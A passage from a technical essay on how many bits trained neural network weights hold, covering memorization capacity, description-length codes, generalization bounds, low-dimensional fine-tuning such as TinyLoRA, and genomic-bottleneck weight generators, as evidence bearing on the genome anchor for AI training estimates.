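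Released models show the same tendency. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41 percent. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning needed a balance between computation per token and data per parameter.

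It is less clear whether mixture-of-experts models keep their facts when quantized. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. It suggests that a large stored capacity may protect mixture-of-experts models from this loss, but notes that Allen-Zhu and Li didn't quantize any.

### The capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model

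If the measured rates hold for larger models, the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters is as follows.

| Data | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 28.8 billion | 3.6 |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 billion | 2.0 |
| Facts, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 billion | 1.0 |
| Facts, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 5.6 billion | 0.7 |

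The BF16 file is 16 gigabytes, so even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of its size. Sixteen billion bits would be enough to store the facts about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, excluding their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This assumes that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than about 0.7 bits per word, which they believe but did not measure.

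An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens can memorize only about one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't have learned mainly by storing its training text.

### From capacity to what a model has learned

Capacity limits how much data a model can have memorized, but an ordinary model may have memorized much less. Most facts on the web don't appear 1,000 times, and they are mixed with text that isn't worth remembering. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text biographies of people who almost never recurred. At 100 exposures, the models stored about one twentieth as many bits of the useful facts as models of the same capacity trained without this junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

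Two models can also be equally skilled but have memorized different amounts of data. Tan, Du and Feng trained an adapter to add three-digit numbers, either by imitating given answers or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for its own correct answers. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they planted two-digit secrets in a task's data, the model trained by imitation stored 92 percent of the secret bits, while the one trained by reinforcement learning stored none.

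Skills differ from facts because a short rule can replace a long list of examples. Song and Ye trained models to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, which means keeping only remainders. For the prime 113, their training set had 6,328 examples, or about 43,000 bits if the answers were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, memorizing them would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that solved nearly all the examples, including ones they hadn't trained on, had slightly fewer parameters than this, so they must have found a rule. Somewhat larger models had enough room to memorize the examples, but they also learned the rule without memorizing first. Song and Ye think this is because small models learn the rule faster than they could memorize the examples, whereas large enough models memorize faster.

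A network can therefore generalize without filling its memory, at least in this task. We also can't infer how much information a skill contains from the number of parameters used to learn it. The rule for modular division fits into a few lines of code, yet networks trained in the ordinary way needed tens of thousands of parameters to learn it. Counting 2 bits for each parameter would greatly overestimate the information in the rule. For the genome anchor, a capacity measured on facts is thus a doubtful rate for whatever DNA contributes to the ability to learn.

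Li also found some evidence that facts and skills behave differently in released models. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, factual scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models scored no higher on obscure facts than older models of the same size, although small models have caught up with much larger older models on reasoning tests. Li's method produces part of the link between factual scores and size, because he dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. That filter doesn't obviously explain why factual scores didn't improve over time. The lack of improvement fits the idea that better training can reduce the number of parameters needed for a skill, but not the number needed for a list of arbitrary facts.

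## Minimum description length of a trained network

A network's storage capacity can be far larger than it needs for the rules it has learned. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the shortest description length, which includes the bits for both facts and rules. This length is the sum of a model term, the bits needed to describe the network, and a data term, the bits needed to encode the data using the network.

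The model that gives the shortest total description depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple model takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.9 bits per label to send, while a complicated one takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.3. The simple model gives the shorter total below 15,000 labels, and the complicated one does above that.

The data term is the cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset. The model term is harder because there are many ways to encode a network. Researchers have mainly used three codes, and the description lengths they give for similar networks can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

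### The two-part code

A standard test uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to send, or 199,000 bits in all. If the sender trains a network to recognize the digits, the labels take few bits to send, but the receiver needs the network too.

In a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights and then the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018) collected figures for good digit classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. With 32-bit weights, the network alone took more than 8.6 million bits, over 40 times as many as the raw labels. A pruned and rounded version took more than 400,000 bits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 166,000 bits of labels, a compressed network took more than 14 million bits.

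Classical statistics similarly predicts that describing a model with d parameters fitted to n examples should take about (d/2) log₂ n bits. Roughly speaking, n examples determine each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and any finer digits are noise. With 60,000 examples, the formula gives 7.9 bits per parameter, or nearly 8 million bits for a network with a million parameters. But it assumes that different parameter settings give different functions and that the data come from the model, and neural networks satisfy neither condition.

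### Bits-back and the variational code

The two-part code wastes bits when many settings of the weights work equally well, because it specifies one of them exactly. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp used what is now called the bits-back argument to recover those bits.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a prior P, a distribution over weights, before training.
2. The sender trains and obtains a distribution Q over settings that work.
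3. The sender picks one setting from Q, using the bits of some unrelated message to make the random choice.
4. The sender transmits that setting in a code built for P, and then the labels.
5. The receiver, who now has the labels, repeats the training, obtains the same Q and works out which bits led to that choice.

The receiver gets the unrelated message for free, so its length comes off the bill. Suppose a weight has 1,024 equally likely values under the prior, and 256 of them work. Sending one value takes 10 bits, but choosing among the 256 carries 8 bits of the other message, so the weight really costs 2 bits. In general the net cost is KL(Q‖P), the quantity that Achille and colleagues call the information in the weights. The whole message, known as the variational code, takes

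KL(Q‖P) + average bits for the labels under Q

With a Gaussian prior, a weight that has to be accurate to a tenth of the prior's spread takes about 3.3 bits to encode on average, while a weight that could be anywhere in the prior takes none. The code therefore leaves out the arbitrary digits that fill most of a BF16 file.

One of Blier and Ollivier's experiments shows how description length differs from a count of memorized data. They gave the MNIST images random labels, which an ordinary network can memorize completely. Under the variational code, the message ended up as long as the raw labels, and the weights held no information. Memorizing random labels only moves bits from the data term to the model term, so it can't shorten the message. With the true labels, the message was shorter than the raw labels, and about half of it described the weights.

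### The prequential code

A prequential code never sends the weights.

1. The two parties agree on an untrained network, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first few labels without any model.
3. Both parties train the network on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next labels with the probabilities that this network gives them.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

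The total length is

Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier data)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. At the end the receiver has all the labels, and can train on them to get the same final network as the sender. In practice, Blier and Ollivier retrained only at certain points and sent the labels in blocks.

| Code | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 kilobits | 166 kilobits |
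| Two-part, compressed network | Over 400 kilobits | Over 14,000 kilobits |
| Variational | 24.1 kilobits | 89.0 kilobits |
| Prequential | 4.10 kilobits | 45.3 kilobits |

The prequential code compressed the MNIST labels to 2.1 percent of their raw size, or 0.07 bits per label, and was about six times shorter than the variational code. (Blier and Ollivier also give 22.2 kilobits for the variational code, which would make the ratio 5.4.) The networks used for the prequential code reached 99.5 percent accuracy on MNIST and 93 percent on CIFAR-10. The network with the shortest variational code for CIFAR-10 was less than 70 percent accurate.

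Anyone who used the variational code would therefore have concluded that the networks that generalize best can't be compressed well. Blier and Ollivier call the reason an open problem. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because changing it made little difference. One possible cause is the usual choice of Q, which treats the weights as independent. Suppose only the sum of two weights matters. Each can vary widely if the other compensates, but a Q with independent weights can't represent this, so it has to specify both weights precisely, and the code includes the bits for both. Imperfect optimization may also contribute, as may the Bayesian approach itself, since even the ideal Q might give a longer code than the prequential one.

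The prequential code avoids the problem because its length depends only on predictions. A network that generalizes well from little data gives a short code, however many parameters it has. The code's weakness is early training, when a big network may predict worse than chance. One of the CIFAR-10 networks beat a uniform guess after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that of uniform guessing until 5,000.

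### Separating the network from the data

A prequential message describes the data and the network together. We can estimate the network's share by subtracting the bits that the same data would take if the receiver already had the final network. Suppose five items take 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits as they arrive, for a total of 7 bits, and the final network could encode each in 0.5 bits, for a total of 2.5. The network's share is then 4.5 bits.

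On a plot of loss against the amount of data seen, this share is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is small if the network learns everything quickly or if the data are random and the loss never falls. It is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

Language models usually see most of their training text once, and their loss often follows a simple formula, in which the part that more data can remove is B/D^β after D tokens. The area is then

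∫₀ᴰ (B/t^β − B/D^β) dt = B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = B·D^(1−β)·β/(1−β) nats

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the most structure a network could extract from D tokens with unlimited computing power.

Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss formula to a large set of training runs, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data recovered from the original paper.

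| Fit | B | β | Network's share | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 128 billion bits | 1.83 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 88 billion bits | 1.25 |

These figures are calculated from fitted curves, not measured on Chinchilla. They may well be too low for the actual run, because the formula describes finished models, whose learning rate had already come down. In a single long run, the loss stays higher until the learning rate drops at the end, so the area is larger.

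I think it is mostly a coincidence that 1.25 to 1.83 is close to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts. The formula contains no parameter count, so the result depends heavily on how much data each parameter gets. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama-3-8B, the two fits give 88 and 49 bits per parameter. The file stores only 16 bits per parameter, so the area can't be the information in those weights.

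The area can be too large because it includes every token that the network predicts worse than it eventually will, whatever the reason. Gradient descent may need thousands of examples to learn something that a sender could explain in a few bits, and the network may later forget some of what it learned. Finzi and colleagues also point out that the prequential total and the encoded length of the data are each upper limits on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits isn't itself an upper limit.

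### A code for the network alone

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a code that describes only the network. The sender has a teacher network, which trains on real text, and a student network, which the receiver will rebuild. At each step, a shared random seed determines a long numbered list of batches of text drawn from the student's predictions. The sender picks one batch by a rule that makes it look like a sample from the teacher, and sends only the batch's number. Both parties then train their copies of the student on that batch.

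Each number takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead that is negligible for large batches. In the three-colour language, where red has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, sending a particular word takes 0.92 bits on average, even with perfect predictions. Sending any word that follows those frequencies takes about 0.66 bits if the student still assigns the colours equal probabilities, and almost nothing once it has learned the frequencies. The sender no longer uses bits to encode the unpredictable details of real text.

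Qiu and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter networks on 2 billion tokens each of web text, text split into single characters, and images. In each case, encoding the student took fewer than 4 bits per parameter, while the full prequential code was longer than the 32-bit file. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, they report about 1 bit per parameter. The largest of these models had about a billion parameters. At that size the learning-curve formula gives about 6 bits per parameter with either fit, so the estimate from the area may be several times too high.

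The rate also falls as a power of model size when the data grow in proportion to the parameters. Among models trained to the same loss, even the total number of bits falls as the models get bigger, because larger networks learn more from each token. Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduced the bits needed to reach a given loss, although it multiplied the parameter count. This is a serious problem for any fixed exchange rate between bits and parameters, since the larger of two equally good models can have the shorter description.

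Some of that saving comes from computation. The receiver has to train the large network to decode its code, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that more computation might shorten the codes of small networks too. Their code also describes the student, not the teacher, so it gives only an approximate copy of a network already trained in the usual way. Nobody can use it to send a large model, because the time needed to find the right batch grows exponentially with the number of bits. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without carrying out the search. That length includes information the student no longer holds, so the shortest description could be shorter.

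Finzi and colleagues used the same code to compare kinds of data. They use "epiplexity" to mean the model's part of the shortest total description achievable with limited computing time. Web text had the most, followed by records of chess games and then images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. They also trained networks to predict simple grid patterns, each generated by a rule that fits in 8 bits. One rule produced output that looked random to the network, which learned almost nothing from it. Another produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the network's description became far longer than the rule. A learner with limited computing time can therefore need many more bits than the process that generated its data.

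### Short descriptions that training doesn't find

All of these lengths are upper limits, and a better code could lower them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With such a code, the total description comes within a constant number of bits of the best possible as the network's depth and input length grow, where the ideal measure of the model is its Kolmogorov complexity. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it could be large compared with a real dataset.

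Their proof also covers a variational code whose length ordinary training methods can minimize. Its prior is a mixture of bell curves, so weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few values. Shaw and colleagues tested the code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

| Starting weights | Training goal | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
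|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest description | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Shortest description | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. The hand-set network's description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained from a random start, and only the hand-set network captures the general rule. In a simpler experiment, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the prior. Its bell curves merged into one during training, which removed the reward for clustering.

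Parity is an extreme case because people already know a very short solution, but it still makes a low number of bits per parameter harder to interpret. If gradient descent usually produces networks that are much more complicated than necessary, their description lengths reflect the training method as well as the task.

Ordinary training seems to favour short descriptions to some extent. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. The networks could use the digits themselves, or colours and watermarks in the images that were correlated with the answer. Colour was easy to learn but not very reliable. The watermarks were highly predictive, but the network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use them.

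As in the example with 15,000 labels, the description-length principle predicts which feature a network should rely on for a given amount of data. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length from the area under a learning curve, as above, and calculated the dataset sizes at which the shortest description should switch from colour to digit shape, or from shape to watermark. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. Increasing the number of watermarks delayed the switch to them, as predicted.

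The agreement suggests that the area reflects how hard a feature is to learn, even if it exaggerates the bits in the weights. But the theory predicts sudden switches between features, whereas the networks moved gradually from one to the next and used both for a while. Marty and colleagues also didn't test tasks with many overlapping features, as real tasks have.

### Short codes and generalization

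A short description can guarantee that a network will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. There are at most 2ᴸ descriptions of L bits, so if L is small, it is unlikely that one of them fits a large dataset by luck. Qiu and colleagues give a standard version of the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent examples and Δ is the largest possible loss. The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. For an error rate, with 60,000 examples and δ at 1 percent, a network with a 1,000-bit description can do at most 7.6 percentage points worse on new data. With a million bits the formula allows a gap of 240 points, which says nothing. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

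Most early bounds for large networks were vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues published the first useful ones for large language models in 2023, but they had to treat each document as one example because the words within a document aren't independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens, rather than documents, as examples. The 2025 paper combined this approach with 4-bit rounding and obtained useful bounds for models that still worked well.

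The main quantity in these newer bounds is C, the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. One term in the bound on the gap is C times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 4 bits per parameter, this term is 1.5 nats per token, which is large for a language model. At 1 bit per parameter it is 0.38. Qiu and colleagues' bounds are tighter than any based on 4-bit rounding, even if the rounding did not make the model worse. For a 247-million-parameter model that predicts single characters, they guarantee a gap of at most 0.26 nats.

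The guarantee covers only the network the code describes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that bounds for a compressed model may not hold for the original. Likewise, a bound for Qiu and colleagues' student may not hold for its teacher, which is a separate network.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the learning curve gives an upper bound, on average, on the description length of the trained weights. The bound is the prequential length minus the code length of the labels under the final network. It holds if the code for the weights is built for the networks that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof also requires the network to fit its training labels well without making them readable from the weights, a condition nobody can check directly for a real network.

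Yang and colleagues then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for another estimate of the information in the weights. But the prequential length is a sum of losses on examples that the network hadn't yet trained on, so the difference is a kind of generalization gap, added up over training. A strong correlation was therefore likely whether or not description length explains generalization. Yang and colleagues haven't tested language models, which don't fit their training text nearly as closely as these classifiers fit their labels.

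The bounds depend on the number of bits in the description per training example, and the parameter count doesn't appear in them. This is their most useful feature for the genome anchor, because it undercuts the assumption that a model's need for data follows from its parameter count. A network with many parameters and a short description can generalize from relatively little data. But the bounds only apply once a network has a low training loss. They don't cover how much data gradient descent needs to get there, so they can't provide a formula based on bits to replace the anchor's.

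## Generating large weight matrices from small descriptions

A fixed procedure can expand a short list of numbers into all the weight matrices of a large network. Training then adjusts only the list. On small image tasks, networks built this way work with less than 0.2 bits per weight. Researchers have also improved a 7-billion-parameter language model by training 13 numbers, but that result depends on what the model had already learned.

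### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few adjustable numbers a network needs. They froze the random starting weights and trained only a list z of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + P·z

Here θ is the full list of D weights, θ₀ holds their starting values, and P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns. Changing one number in z moves every weight, each by its own random multiple of that change. A random-number generator can recreate θ₀ and P from two seeds, so the file only has to store the seeds and z.

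Suppose 1,000 weights are divided into ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten constraints, so training with d = 10 adjustable numbers is enough. The smallest d at which training succeeds is called the intrinsic dimension. For real networks, Li and colleagues counted anything above 90 percent of the ordinary network's performance as success, because under a stricter standard, tiny changes in accuracy changed the result a lot.

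| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
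| The video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

(A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.)

At 32 bits each, 750 numbers take 24,000 bits, or 0.12 bits for each weight in the MNIST network. I wouldn't read much into that ratio. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so a wider network has fewer bits per weight just because it has more weights.

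The 24,000 bits are also only an upper limit, and probably a loose one. Memorizing random labels took 3.8 numbers per label, or about 122 bits, although a label contains only 3.3 bits. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code for the MNIST labels took 4,100 bits and gave a more accurate network.

Choosing the subspace more carefully lowers the dimension, though not necessarily the number of bits. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its subspace from the path of an ordinary training run, which cut the dimension by another factor of ten and gave almost the same accuracy as regular training. But no seed can recreate such a subspace, so the receiver would need every one of its directions, each a vector as long as the full list of weights.

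The result also varies greatly with the task. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to satisfy physical equations reached the same loss with 10 adjustable numbers as with all their weights. A network trained on ImageNet needed more than 40 percent as many adjustable numbers as it had weights. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) points out that a low dimension doesn't reduce the computing resources needed to run a network, since the computer still has to use the expanded weights.

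### Fine-tuning with a handful of numbers

The same method works much better when θ₀ is a pretrained model. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights. Reaching 90 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning required training 207 numbers on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on QQP, a similar test with pairs of questions.

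The 90 percent rule is lenient on yes-or-no questions. If full fine-tuning gives 85 percent accuracy, the threshold is 76.5 percent, which keeps only about three quarters of the advantage over random guessing.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds a pair of thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix, which takes at least 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinyLoRA instead takes the strongest patterns in each existing matrix W, found by singular value decomposition, and mixes them in new proportions:

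W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes). The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table. In the same table, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 with 196. Fine-tuning all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another paper, so differences in testing may explain some of the gain.

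These results required reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it scored only 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 numbers. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to absorb the wording of each solution along with the useful part, whereas reinforcement learning adds only information about which answers were right. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit per answer. Their GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem in each pass, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits.

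Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models and found that how well it works depends heavily on the model. Training four numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA with 81 million numbers. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four numbers.

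They also replaced the usual training with a gradient-free search that tries values and counts correct answers. Searching over a single number raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 5.8 points.

### Why a small update says little about the model

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, but they are useless without the pretrained model, which takes up about 122 billion bits. The 208 bits describe the difference between two models, and a small difference can have a large effect. For example, the 17-byte instruction "show your working" contains no arithmetic but can change how a model answers.

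Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights, so that training only has to change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to change how high a robot holds an object while carrying it, which is plainly a matter of style.

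Better starting models also need fewer trained values, which is hard to explain if those values contain the skill itself. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling during pretraining, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. Larger models also needed fewer trained values. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend with model size, and found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained values as Qwen models for the same performance.

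A short update is still useful for proving that fine-tuning generalizes. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA. They then used TinyLoRA to train a second copy to imitate the first, and rounded each of its trained numbers to one of five values. The second copy kept 84 to 97 percent of the first's accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The penalty in their bound implies that the update takes a few thousand bits. The accuracy guaranteed by the bound was only 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

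The bound counts the bits in the update and treats the pretrained model as given. The 13 numbers also leave out the 7.6 billion parameters that pretraining had already set, so they can't be used as P, the genome anchor's parameter count.

### The genomic bottleneck

Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a model of how a small genome might make this possible. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so its genome could easily list every connection between them. Shuvaev et al. estimate that a list for the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the human genome holds. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring neurons together.

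In this model, a small network represents the genome and generates the weights of a large network. Each unit in the large network has a short binary label. For MNIST, the labels have 10 bits, and a pixel's label gives its row and column. The small network takes the labels of two units as input and outputs the weight between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in the weight matrix. Each layer of the large network has its own small network.

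Training alternates between the two networks.

1. Train the large network on its task for a while.
2. Train the small network to output the weights that the large network now has.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations.
4. Repeat, 500 times in all.

Each round pushes the large network towards weights that a simple rule can generate, so the method does more than compress a finished network. For CIFAR-10, Shuvaev and colleagues used a nine-layer large network and had to blend in the generated weights gradually, because a deep network can't train with weights from an untrained generator.

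They report compression as a ratio of parameter counts. The bits per weight below assume 16 bits for each number in the small networks.

| Task and large network | Numbers stored | Compression | Bits per weight | Accuracy before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 636,010 parameters | 1,973 | 322× | 0.050 | 94% |
| | 1,353 | 470× | 0.034 | 91% |
| | 613 | 1,038× | 0.015 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,369,738 parameters | 14,958 | 92× | 0.17 | 76% |
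| | 9,378 | 146× | 0.11 | 72% |
| | 3,798 | 361× | 0.044 | 56% |

Ordinary training reached 98 percent accuracy on MNIST and 89 percent on CIFAR-10, so even the mildest compression tested tripled the error rate on MNIST and more than doubled it on CIFAR-10. Shuvaev and colleagues also report good compression on ImageNet.

With further training on CIFAR-10, the generated networks followed the same learning curve as a network with random starting weights, but started from a later point on it. On MNIST, the researchers also shuffled the generated weights. Accuracy then started at chance but rose much faster than from an ordinary random start, so part of the benefit for later learning on MNIST may come from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

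Labels and a generator may not be more compact than a random subspace. Using a random subspace, Li and colleagues needed 750 numbers to reach about 90 percent accuracy on MNIST. Labels and a generator reached 79 percent with 613 numbers and 91 percent with 1,353. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The generator has an advantage in scaling, since doubling the number of units in a layer adds only one digit to each label.

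Generated weights helped with a new task only in some cases. Weights from a generator trained on MNIST made learning on pictures of clothing slightly slower than random weights did. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the CIFAR-10 weights did, using 92 times fewer values. Using only the generated first layer worked better than copying that layer directly, and the network reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Using only the last two generated layers slowed learning.

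Shuvaev and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. For the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as the fully trained one after compression by a factor of about 3,500. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, they report excellent performance at a factor of 4.9. As with the random subspaces, the compression ratio mostly reflects how oversized the original network was. The original HalfCheetah network had only 6,092 parameters, and the two generators are similar in size, with about 920 numbers for BeamRider and 1,240 for HalfCheetah.

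Compression seems to have improved the cheetah's behaviour. Uncompressed networks often made it tumble or slide on its back, which earns a good score. The generated networks made it run normally, and they adapted faster to a 50 percent increase in gravity.

### A generated network for memory tasks

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a similar generator for a network with memory. The network reads a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. In one task, it determines whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 to a limit N. In the other, it compares the latest digit with earlier digits.

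The network consists of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. Once the first module can handle two digits, training adds a copy of it for three digits, then another for four, and so on. The connections within each copy stay fixed, but those from one module to the next have to differ. Hamidi and colleagues either trained these connections directly or had a small network generate them from three inputs: the two neurons' positions and the module's number.

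Both versions solved the tasks up to N = 40, which takes about 243,000 connections between modules at 80 neurons per module. Going by the sizes in the paper, the generator needs only about 3,000 numbers. This total hardly grows as modules are added, but it does grow with the number of neurons per module, because each position has its own list of ten trained numbers instead of Shuvaev and colleagues' fixed binary label.

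The generated connections were also far more regular. Their correlation from one module to the next averaged 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained connections. Generated networks with small modules were more robust to random changes in their weights. But some generators took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

The generator supplies only part of this network. Ordinary training still sets the connections inside the first module and those that read out the answers. The task also suits a generator unusually well, because checking for an odd number of ones repeats the same simple operation at every step. Shaw and colleagues' hand-set network for this problem took only 870 bits.

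### What a small generator can hold

Neither study tried to generate the weights of a language model, which would be much harder. A generator described in K bits, like any K-bit file, can supply at most K bits of arbitrary facts, however many weights it produces.

Compressing an 8-billion-parameter language model by the factor of 322 achieved in the MNIST experiment would leave a generator with about 25 million parameters, or 400 million bits at 16 bits each. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, the full model could store 16 billion bits of facts, so the generator could supply at most 2.5 percent of them. It might do better with grammar or habits of reasoning, which are more like rules, but digit recognition and parity are too simple to be good evidence of this.

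Further training can raise a generated MNIST network's accuracy from 94 percent towards 98, but it changes the large network's own weights, so the generator's 1,973 stored numbers no longer describe the network. Similarly, we might learn from a generator's size how many bits a newborn animal's abilities require, but not how many an adult's brain contains.

Generating weights also closely resembles the two-stage system that Cotra described. If P in her formula were the generator's size, making it 322 times smaller would cut the data requirement by a factor of about 100. The experiments show no such reduction. On MNIST, Shuvaev and colleagues' procedure showed the large network 5 million images, or 83 passes through the training set, compared with about 20 passes for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it took 5,000 passes. The extra passes repeated the same images, so they required more computation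 but no more distinct examples, and the experiments do not establish whether a generator could learn from fewer.

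## The training recipe as a description of the weights

A training run is a program that turns code, data and a random seed into weights. If these inputs always produce the same weights, they describe the weights completely. This description can be much shorter or much longer than the weights, depending mainly on whether the receiver already has the data.

### Kolmogorov complexity

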